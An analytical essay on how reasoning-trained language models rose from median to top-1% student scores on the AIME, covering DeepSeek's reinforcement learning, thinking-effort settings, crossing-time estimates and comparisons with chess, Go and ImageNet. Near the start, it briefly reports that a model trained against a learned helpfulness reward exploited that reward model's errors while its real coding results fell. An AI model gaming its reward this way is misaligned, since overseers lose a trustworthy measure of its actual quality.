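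According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's training data included 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests to international Olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

Tasks without a checkable answer are harder to reward. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts mathematics and code with helpful chatbot text, where the reward depends on subjective preferences. Developers usually train a second model to imitate those preferences, and the first model can learn to exploit the second's mistakes. This happened when DeepSeek used such a model to reward helpfulness. The reward kept rising over several hundred steps while the trained model's results on programming contests got worse.

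A checkable answer doesn't remove this problem entirely. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right number through a false assumption gets the same reward as a sound one.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying the method directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

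Guo and colleagues report that the model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% (2.3 points) to 77.9% (11.7 points) over the run. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave the final score as 71.0%, about two problems in 30 lower. Both versions report 86.7% with a majority vote.

The same plot marks the average human score, which the supplement gives as 37.8%. This matches the average of the mean scores on the two 2024 exams. The model therefore began the run in the bottom quarter of students, passed the average student, and ended in the top 13%.

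During DeepSeek's training run, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not depend on length, so longer attempts must have been right more often for training to make them more common. DeepSeek cut off attempts at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when it doubled the limit. Both the average length and the score then jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting off attempts that could have succeeded.

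DeepSeek also counted the words in the model's working that often signal a check or a change of approach, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their number grew to 5 to 7 times what it was at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Longer answers contain more of every word, so the counts alone can't show that the model checked its work more often per page.

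The base model was already fairly good at mathematics. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, the collection of mostly easier contest problems, accuracy rose from about 55% early in the run to about 90%. According to the supplement, the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. That text came from web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers can't have come from the released o1 models, because the text ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1.

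DeepSeek trained several other models from the same base, which makes them useful to compare. The scores below are for single attempts on AIME 2024.

| Model | Training after the base model | AIME 2024 | Points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 15.6% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning, for general use | 39.2% | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of long working | 59.0% | 8.9 |
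| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.9% | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in alternating stages | 79.8% | 12.0 |

The most surprising result is Dev1's 43-point gain from only thousands of examples, which are far too few to teach a model much new mathematics. The examples mostly showed the model how to use what it already knew, by writing out long working and checking it. But DeepSeek had made them from R1-Zero's correct solutions, so they depended on the earlier reinforcement learning.

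### Thinking time

Once a model has had this training, its developer or user can raise its score by letting it write more. OpenAI's announcement of o1 plots the model's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME against training compute (the computing used for reinforcement learning) and, separately, against test-time compute (the computing used to answer). Accuracy rises smoothly in both plots.

Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a steady climb means that each doubling of computing adds about the same number of points. OpenAI gave no figures for the data on either plot, so outsiders can't work out how much each doubling raised the score.

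The effort settings on OpenAI's later models allow a rough estimate. Balunovic and colleagues ran o3-mini and o4-mini at three settings each on AIME 2025. The costs and token counts below are averages over all the final-answer contests each model was tested on, not just the AIME.

| Model and effort | Tokens per problem | Cost per contest | AIME 2025 | Points out of 15 | Place among students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
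| o3-mini, low | 2,511 | $0.34 | 48.3% ± 8.9 | 7.2 | Above the median |
| o3-mini, medium | 6,892 | $0.92 | 76.7% ± 7.6 | 11.5 | Top 13% |
| o3-mini, high | 14,526 | $1.92 | 86.7% ± 6.1 | 13.0 | Top 1% |
| o4-mini, low | 2,433 | $0.36 | 61.7% ± 8.7 | 9.3 | Above the median |
| o4-mini, medium | 6,549 | $0.92 | 84.2% ± 6.5 | 12.6 | Top 13%, just under the top-1% line |
| o4-mini, high | – | $1.86 | 91.7% ± 4.9 | 13.8 | Top 1% |

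Raising o3-mini from low to high effort costs about $1.60 more per contest. The gains shrink as the score approaches 100%. Moving from low to medium effort added 28 points, and moving from medium to high added 10.

o3-mini's error rate fell more regularly, from 51.7% at low effort to 23.3% at medium and 13.3% at high. In both steps, it dropped by about 40% for each doubling of the tokens used. With only three settings and wide intervals, this describes one model and does not establish a general rule.

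Length can't be the whole explanation, because some models write a lot and still score badly. The smallest model that DeepSeek tuned on R1's output, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 20,106 tokens per problem and scored 20.0%, while GPT-5 averaged 15,390 and scored 95.0%.

Models can also score differently when their answers are about the same length. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which lack reasoning training, averaged around 2,500 tokens and scored 25.0% and 27.5%. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, at low effort, also used about 2,500 tokens and scored 48.3% and 61.7%. These models come from different companies and differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that reasoning training makes a model's working better as well as longer.

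Extra computing also does little for a model that can't build on its earlier steps. DeepSeek tested GPT-4o and R1 on 366 problems from 93 contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. A majority vote among 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than one R1 attempt but barely raised GPT-4o's score. Each attempt in a vote starts from the beginning, so a later one can't correct an earlier one. R1 can notice a mistake and go back within a single chain of thought. It also uses more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

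### Larger models, more mathematics and contamination

Over the same period, companies also built larger models, trained them on more mathematics and possibly included test problems in the data. Models without reasoning training show roughly how much those changes alone could raise scores. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o scored 11.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 25.0%. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model as V3 but with reasoning training, scored 70.0%.

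DeepSeek released V3 and R1 before students took the 2025 exam, so contamination is an unlikely cause of the 45-point gap between their scores. The two models share an architecture and a base and differ only in their later training, so neither size nor the mathematics in the pre-training data can be the cause.

DeepSeek's own tests on AIME 2025 show a similar gap, with V3 scoring 3.3 out of 15 and R1 scoring 11.3. DeepSeek also ran both models on the 2024 AMC 12, so it could calculate their Olympiad indexes, which are usually unavailable for models. V3's index was 131.3, close to the human average of 123.7. R1's was 256.7, above all four USAMO cutoffs for 2025.

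R1 scored 58 points higher than GPT-4o, and V3 scored 13 points higher. By this count, about three quarters of R1's lead over GPT-4o came from reasoning training and the longer answers that go with it. The rest came from V3's advantages over GPT-4o, which could include more mathematics data. The split is approximate because the causes interact. For example, the same reinforcement learning might have added less to a weaker base model.

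DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 update scored 50.0%, which complicates the comparison. If DeepSeek achieved this without reinforcement learning on checkable answers, ordinary improvements could raise scores more than the original V3's result suggests. But the original V3 had already had some reinforcement learning, and the update may have had more. The update also wrote longer answers, averaging 3,828 tokens compared with 2,462, and came out after the exam. At most, its score shows that a model not sold as a reasoning model could reach the middle of the student range.

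o3-mini's score is also evidence against size as the main cause. At high effort, o3-mini scored higher than o1 at medium effort, and its price suggests that it is a much smaller model. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, but a contest cost $1.92 with o3-mini and $24.06 with o1, for similar numbers of tokens.

DeepSeek's smaller models support the same conclusion. DeepSeek made them by tuning existing open models on 800,000 samples, most of them long solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%. Both started from Alibaba's mathematics models, which shows that the gains from specialised data and from training on long solutions can be combined. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, which had only the specialised data, scored 30.0%.

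### Ability the base model already had

These comparisons show that reinforcement learning raised the scores, but not whether it taught models new mathematics or made them more reliable at mathematics they could already do. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test which it did under controlled conditions, mostly on small models.

The strongest evidence for better reliability comes from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which examines 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The earlier version solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each. It solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, so reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

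Grade-school problems are far easier than the AIME, however. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while longer training can modestly improve its reasoning. R1-Zero's training run was long, so its gains could come from both effects.

Some habits of reasoning models also appear before training. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tracks keywords for reflection and checking in a 32-billion-parameter model. The paper's measure of these keywords was already about 0.1 on AIME 2024 before the first training step and rose during training. Smaller base models often had less capacity for complex reasoning that training could develop.

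That agrees with *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which varies the amount of pre-training directly. The experiments mostly use chess because the whole process can be controlled. Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pre-trained on human games and then trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, how well a model had predicted the games was a good guide to its final puzzle score. The speed of improvement rose roughly in line with the amount of pre-training text. A mathematics model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

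These results suggest that better base models and reinforcement learning multiply each other's effects, which would help explain why scores rose so quickly once companies combined them. However, the evidence is for small models, and mostly for chess.

The data used between pre-training and reinforcement learning matters too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests mid-training, which is usually further training on selected text at this point. With the same total computing, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard tasks unlike those in the training data. A company that adds mathematics text during mid-training could therefore raise its AIME score, and outsiders would credit the gain to reinforcement learning.

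Only one of these studies directly measures whether training lets a model solve AIME problems it could not solve before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts the problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), before and after training. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a curriculum version. A curriculum generally gives a model its problems in a planned order, often from easier to harder. The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

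| Starting model | Ordinary, AIME 2024 | Ordinary, AIME 2025 | Curriculum, AIME 2024 | Curriculum, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.3 | 0.0 | +12.2 | +18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +3.3 | 0.0 | +13.3 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.3 | +24.4 | +26.7 | +21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −16.7 | −10.0 | +6.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | −3.3 | +3.3 | +3.3 | +6.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the number of reachable AIME problems in four of the ten comparisons and reduced it in another four. A model can score higher on single attempts and still lose problems it used to solve occasionally, because training makes its successful methods more common and its other methods rarer. The curriculum version increased the number in nine comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

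The measure may also count lucky guesses as solved problems, since 256 random guesses would include the correct answer to an AIME problem about 23% of the time. A model whose wrong answers vary widely makes more lucky guesses than one that repeats the same mistake. Training that makes answers more uniform could therefore lower the count without reducing mathematical ability, which may explain some of the negative figures in the table.

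## How many months the crossing took

The crossing is the rise of the best model score from the median qualifier's score to the top-1% line. By the simplest count it took 4.6 months, from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on September 12, 2024 to its release of o3-mini on January 31, 2025. Other defensible counts range from zero to more than two years, because the start and end points are not clear-cut and the count also depends on the exam, the scoring scheme and whether announcement or release dates are used.

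### Where it starts and ends

The median student scored 5 out of 15 points, or 33.3%, on each paper of AIME 2024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024, solved 9.3% of those problems in single attempts. o1-preview solved 44.6%, or 6.7 points. The best general-purpose model therefore passed the median on September 12, when OpenAI released o1-preview. GPT-4o is the natural point of comparison for the period before that.

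GPT-4o marks the start of the crossing only because it was OpenAI's leading model until o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick all came out later, and Balunovic and colleagues measured them at between 3.3% and 27.5% on AIME 2025, where the median student scored 40%.

The end date of the crossing is also uncertain. The top-1% line on AIME 2025 is 84.4%. o3-mini at high effort scored 86.7% ± 6.1, so its interval extends below the line, to 80.6%. o1 had scored 81.7%, with an interval that extends up to 88.6%, so it may already have reached the line. The first model whose whole interval lies above the line is o4-mini at high effort, with 91.7% ± 4.9. OpenAI released it on April 16, 2025, two months after students took the exam, so its training data, unlike o3-mini's, could have included the problems.

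Combining each start with each finish gives these spans in months:

| Start | To o3-mini (first above the line) | To o4-mini (first clear of the line) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | 22.6 | 25.1 |

The last row is the least certain, because OpenAI gave no AIME score for GPT-4. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which came out eight months later, solved one problem in 30, so GPT-4's score was presumably near zero.

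### Other exams, schemes and dates

In the table above, the crossing starts on AIME 2024 and finishes on AIME 2025. The table also uses only single-attempt scores and release dates. Changing any one of these choices has a large effect on the number of months.

| Change | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count reranked scores | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | o1, September 12, 2024 | 0 |
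| Use AIME 2025 only | o1, December 17, 2024 | o3-mini, January 31, 2025 | 1.5 |
| Count announced models and probable votes | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | o3 preview, December 20, 2024 | 3.3 |
| Use AIME 2024 only, with OpenAI's lower score for o3-mini | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 31, 2025 | 6.6 |
| Require a lead that would hold on any AIME | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 10.8 |

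The figure is zero months because OpenAI published o1-preview's single-attempt score and the full o1's reranked score of 13.9 points in the same announcement. The o1 score is above 13, which was probably where the top 1% began that year.

The 1.5-month figure mostly reflects which models were tested. Balunovic and colleagues did not run o1-preview on AIME 2025, so the first model above the median in their results is o1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates o1's release to December 17, 2024. The crossing would also start on that date if contamination inflated o1-preview's AIME 2024 score by 10 percentage points or more.

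On AIME 2024, the end date of the crossing depends on which of OpenAI's two scores for o3-mini is right. A score of 87.3% puts the model just above 13 points, and 83.6% puts it below. If the lower score is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to pass 13 points.

The finish date can be checked against HMMT, the harder student tournament, where the top-1% line is 66.8%, well below the maximum score. On the February 2025 problems, Balunovic and colleagues measured o1 at 48.3%, o3-mini at 67.5% and o4-mini at 82.5%. As on the AIME, o3-mini was the first to reach the line and o4-mini the first to clear it by a wide margin. The paper gives no median for HMMT, so the start date can't be checked in the same way.

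For most practical purposes, release dates and single attempts are the right choice. A teacher who sets problems as homework is concerned with models that students can use and will mostly ask only once, so for that teacher the crossing took 4.6 months. The 7.1-month figure applies to the claim that a model beat the top 1%, rather than matched it. For estimating how much warning such a change gives, the better starting point is GPT-4o, because its score was no sign that a model would match the best students within a year. Counting from there, the crossing took 8.6 or 11.1 months. The count from GPT-4 suits comparisons with chess and Go, which start at a beginner's level.

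### Steady growth on a capped scale

The best AIME score barely changed until the middle of 2024, then rose sharply. This is partly because scores can't go below 0 or above 15, so a model that improves at a constant pace will seem to improve slowly near the bottom of the scale, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

Log-odds remove much of this distortion. If a model solves a share p of the problems, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

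log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has +2.2. A rise of one unit in log-odds multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale. The hypothetical model below gains half a unit every month.

| Month | Log-odds | Score | Points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.7 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 1.8 |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0% | 7.5 |
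| 8 | 1 | 73.1% | 11.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 88.1% | 13.2 |
| 12 | 3 | 95.3% | 14.3 |

The model's score rises by about one point in the first two months and by 3.5 points in months 6 to 8, though its underlying rate of progress stays the same. The score goes from the 2025 median to the top-1% line in just over four months.

There are good reasons to use this scale for exams. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the logistic curve is standard in item response theory, the statistics behind many human tests. In that theory, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the problem's difficulty. METR fitted such curves to results on the OTIS Mock AIME and found that their slope stayed about the same as models improved, but on GPQA, the set of graduate science questions, the relationship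 weakened as scores approached the maximum.

### Does a step remain?

These are the scores in log-odds, with percentages in brackets. All are from single attempts without tools, except possibly the 87.3% for o3-mini, which comes from the OpenAI chart, where this is slightly unclear.

| Model | Released | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, first version | Nov 2023 | −3.4 (3.3%) | – | – |
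| GPT-4o | May 2024 | −2.3 (9.3%) | −2.0 (11.7%) | −2.8 (5.8%) |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | −0.2 (44.6%) | – | – |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 1.1 (74.4%) | 1.5 (81.7%) | −0.1 (48.3%) |
| o3-mini, high effort | Jan 2025 | 1.9 (87.3%) | 1.9 (86.7%) | 0.7 (67.5%) |
| o4-mini, high effort | Apr 2025 | – | 2.4 (91.7%) | 1.6 (82.5%) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | – | 2.9 (95.0%) | 2.0 (88.3%) |

The best OpenAI score on AIME 2024 rose by about 1 percentage point a month from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o and by about 9 points a month from GPT-4o to o1-preview, a ninefold acceleration. In log-odds, the pace rose a little under threefold, from 0.18 to 0.51 units a month. The choice of scale therefore accounts for much of the apparent acceleration, but not all of it.

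The pace over longer periods, in units per month, looks like this:

| Period | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o | 0.18 | – | – |
| GPT-4o to o1's release | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| o1's release to GPT-5 | – | 0.19 | 0.27 |

On the AIME, progress sped up between GPT-4o and o1 and then returned to about its earlier pace. The change in pace was much milder on HMMT, where scores rose by 0.41 units a month from o1 to o4-mini, about as fast as from GPT-4o to o1, and slowed only after that. This looks more like a year of fast progress than a jump in one month. Part of the gain after o1 comes from a difference in settings, because Balunovic and colleagues ran o1 at medium effort and the later models at high effort.

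The earliest score, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.3%, is the least reliable because it reflects one right answer out of 30. With two right answers, the early pace would have been 0.06 units a month instead of 0.18, and the later acceleration would look larger. But the AIME scores alone can't rule out a true success rate of 0.5%, which would produce at least one right answer in 30 about 14% of the time. If that were the true rate, the early pace would have been 0.49 units a month, and there would have been no acceleration.

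The step is also smaller when measured against specialist models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which did not have o1's kind of reasoning training, scored 30% on AIME 2024 in the same month as o1-preview. That score is −0.8 in log-odds, only 0.6 below o1-preview's. The full o1 was 1.9 ahead of the Qwen model, and that step is hard to dispute.

Because an exam score averages over easy and hard problems, a model that improves steadily will gain log-odds a little more slowly around 50% than near 5% or 95%. The fast stretch in the AIME series is in the middle, so the averaging makes the improvement there look smaller than it was.

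### How large the step was

AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI progress, measures a jump in technology by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies this measure to the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every entrant in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least 25%. The jump was worth less than ten years of earlier progress, the project's threshold, even though AlexNet has a reputation as a breakthrough. This held whether AI Impacts measured the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

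The same method gives a modest jump for September 2024. At the earlier pace of 0.18 units a month, the best AIME 2024 score would have reached log-odds of about −1.6 by September 12. o1-preview scored 1.4 units above that, which put it seven to eight months ahead of the earlier pace. The o1 score that OpenAI published the same day was 2.6 units above it, or about fifteen months ahead. These estimates are as uncertain as the early pace, but even the larger one would have to be eight times as large to reach ten years.

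Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the jump in computing instead of time. It estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, MATH and Mock AIME, the early reasoning models raised scores by as much as about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

Broader measures also show faster progress, although they don't agree on when it began. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, its best value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and a smaller acceleration in METR's measure of task length to October 2024. When a series has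 few points, a statistical break can easily appear some months from its cause, so the exact month is uncertain and the April date is not strong evidence against reasoning training as the cause.

### Gaps between releases

The best score changes only when a company releases a model. OpenAI released no stronger flagship for four months after GPT-4o, so the record stays flat and then jumps, even if the company's internal models were improving throughout. OpenAI also announced the o1-preview and o1 scores together. If it had published o1-preview's score in July and o1's in November, the chart would have shown a more gradual rise.

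If the best log-odds had risen in a straight line between releases, the best score would have passed the 2024 median around August 15, 2024, and reached the 2025 top-1% line around January 9, 2025. The crossing would then have taken 4.8 months, close to the 4.6 months measured from release dates. Without the straight-line assumption, the best score could have passed the median at any time between the releases of GPT-4o and o1-preview, and reached the top-1% line at any time between the releases of o1 and o3-mini, so the crossing could have taken as little as 3.2 months or as long as 8.6.

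Missing models can also change a trend. METR found a steeper trend in overall AIME scores it had collected online than in individual Mock AIME answers. It thought this was probably because the online data lacked scores for early 2024 models. The AIME 2025 series above has the same gap, since GPT-4o is the only model in it from before December 2024.

Thinking effort also makes the length of the crossing harder to measure. Raising o3-mini from low to high effort increases its score by 1.9 units of log-odds, nearly the whole gap between the median and the top 1%. A company's choice of default effort can therefore change a model's score by more than half a year's worth of progress.

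### A narrow band of people

The crossing covers only the upper half of AIME participants, who had already outscored most AMC entrants, and most adults have never entered a mathematics contest.

No one seems to have published a trial of ordinary adults on the AIME, but scores on easier problems offer a little evidence. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects human scores on common AI benchmarks. On Level 5 of MATH, the hardest level of that benchmark, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes the Mock AIME, 45 problems written by students in an Olympiad training programme, as harder than MATH Level 5. Since the PhD student missed most of the easier problems, a typical adult would probably score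 close to zero on the AIME.

Compared with all adults, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.5 points in November 2023 may already have been as good as most people could do. Models would then have passed the middle of the human range before anyone tested them on this exam, and the crossing from there to the top-1% line would have taken years, much longer than the crossing from the median qualifier.

The policy lab has tried to date the full crossing on technical and scientific benchmarks by placing groups of people on the same capability scale as the models, as if each group were another model. A line fitted to the best models passed the average human in December 2022, the "skilled generalist" (for example, a PhD student working outside their own field) in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. The crossing from average human to expert therefore took 29 months.

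On this scale, the average human scores 0.55, the domain expert 2.54 and the top performer 4.53, so the top performer is as far above the expert as the expert is above the average human. The lab warns that most groups have only two to four data points. The top performers are people such as the Olympiad gold medallist, and an AIME score is weak evidence of ability above the expert level.

### The ceiling

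The top 1% began at about 12.7 points out of 15 on AIME 2025, so everyone above that threshold scored within little more than two points of each other. A student or model that finds the exam routine gets the same 15 as one that just manages a perfect paper.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer adds new releases to its *AIME* leaderboard because scores have saturated. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result, at 98.13%, and GPT-5.2 had 96.88%. OpenAI had reported 100% for GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025. The two GPT-5.2 figures do not contradict each other, because Vals AI used problems from both the 2024 and 2025 exams, but its result suggests that GPT-5.2 is not quite perfect at this level. Vals AI had earlier written that no model had mastered the test.

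Chess ratings have no maximum, so unlike AIME scores, they can show how far the best program is ahead of the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the highest human rating as 2882 and the best program's as 3558 in July 2020. That 676-point difference is almost as large as the 700 points between an average player and a professional.

Two methods get around the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* puts models on a common scale using MATH Level 5, Mock AIME, the MathArena contests and the much harder FrontierMath, so a model that has reached the top score on one test can still gain on another. METR converts scores into a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

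For the Mock AIME, METR had to estimate the human times. Thomas Kwa, who had taken the AIME four times, assumed that the longest problem takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 5 to 24 minutes per problem over a three-hour exam. He then adjusted for the chance of failure, using a student who scores about 10 points and has an estimated 98% chance of solving problem 1 and 10% chance of solving problem 15. If the adjustment divides each time by the chance of success, as METR did for a computer-use benchmark, the last problem counts as about four hours of work.

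On this measure, the time horizon doubled about every three months. At that rate it would have grown nearly threefold in the 4.6 months between o1-preview and o3-mini, and about thirteenfold between GPT-4o and o4-mini. METR found no sign that growth was slowing in any of the domains it examined. The measure's accuracy depends on its time estimates, though, and METR notes that many horizons are extrapolations beyond the longest tasks in the benchmark.

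### Chess, Go, photographs and the AIME

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several other tasks, usually from beginner level to the level of the best players.

| Task | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Program rated about 800, a beginner's level, 1957 | Program rated above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Program that beat novices, about 1956 | Chinook became champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
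| Go | Programs already better than beginners, 1987 | AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Programs that could beat a new player, 1998 | AlphaStar beat a strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Better than an untrained person, 2012 | Better than a trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| AIME, whole range | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5.2's perfect score, December 2025 | About 33 months |
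| AIME, median to top 1% | o1-preview, September 2024 | o3-mini, January 2025 | 4.6 months |

The draughts figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the StarCraft figures from Korzekwa (2020), and the Go figures from Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

The board games' crossings also start near the bottom, so the fairest comparison is with the AIME's whole range. Language models crossed it in 33 months, more than ten times faster than programs crossed any of the board games' ranges and about as fast as the ImageNet crossing. The narrower AIME crossing, which took a few months, has a rough equivalent in chess. From 1957 to 2006 the best chess program gained about 43 rating points a year on average, so the 700 points from an average player to a professional would have taken some 16 years. Average chess players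 are a less select group than AIME qualifiers, which makes the chess distance longer, but that can't account for most of the difference.

The choice of starting point has caused confusion in other fields too. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, even with a large handicap in their favour, to beating any human. The programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion. Both figures are correct, and the 4.6 months on the AIME is comparable to the six months because it also counts from a late starting point.

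The post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* proposes timing a crossing from the first system to reach a minimal human level to the first superhuman one. Under this rule, the few hours in which AlphaZero taught itself chess don't count as a crossing, because chess programs had reached a beginner's level decades earlier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 198-hour training run is a similar case on the AIME, because it started from a base model that the field had taken years to develop.

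The three-year figure for ImageNet is based on few human scores. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) sets the untrained level at the median of five of the project's own staff and friends, who scored between 74% and 89% with no time limit. The trained level is the error rate of the better of two annotators, 5.1% on 1,500 images. Few people have practised the task seriously, so the human range may be wider and the crossing may have taken longer. The AIME has a much better baseline, because thousands of motivated students take it every year under exam conditions.

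### Why the spans differ so much

One explanation is that human brains differ much less from each other than from the brains of other animals, so AI should need little extra engineering to get from mediocre to excellent human ability, and should get there quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has defended a version of this view. Board games are the exception under this explanation.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the similarity of human brains is little evidence of how long AI will need to cross the range between them. New harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people will differ noticeably in ability however hard it is to design a better brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part won't necessarily make it better. AI Impacts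 also finds that measured human differences are large. In one Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, a third of entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100.

AI crossed the human range quickly on the AIME, an intellectual task outside board games, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's side. AI Impacts cautions that most of its slow cases are board games and that the pattern may be less common elsewhere. On the quiz show Jeopardy, AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best. AI Impacts estimates that crossing the whole human range there would have taken at least a decade, because champions occupy only a small part of it. The same correction applies to the AIME, so 33 months is a better figure for this argument than 4.6 months.

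The fast crossing may reflect the training method more than the human range. AI Impacts notes that past crossing times are less informative when performance improves in a substantially different way from before. Its example is an AI that improves itself, and the AIME may be a milder case. The models that crossed the human range had learned from an enormous amount of human mathematical writing before reinforcement learning began, a head start that early chess programs didn't have.

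## What an AIME score says about mathematical skill

A student who scores 13 on the AIME usually has other mathematical abilities that the exam doesn't test. The MAA relies on this when it uses the scores to choose students for a proof contest. It is tempting to credit a model that scores 13 with the same abilities, and the argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Students who score 13 can usually do related things. They can explain why an answer is right, do well on harder contests and notice when a solution has failed.
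2. A model that scores 13 can solve the same kinds of problems, including new ones.
3. The model solves them in a way that brings the related abilities with it.

The AIME 2025 results of models released before the exam are good evidence that models can solve new problems. It is much less certain that they can also justify and check their answers. Students practise finding, justifying and checking answers together, so these abilities tend to grow together. But reinforcement learning on final answers rewards only the answer, and DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training questions. Proof contests are the most direct test of whether models learned to justify answers anyway.

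### Proofs at the 2025 USAMO

The USAMO has six problems worth 7 points each, and students earn the points with complete written arguments. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave the 2025 problems to eleven reasoning models, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each problem four times and was told to write out every step of the proof, not just state the result.

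Four judges marked the solutions. All had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges marked each solution independently. The USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the team wrote one with partial credit, using solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forums that the judges had checked. The solutions were anonymous, except those of five models that the team added later.

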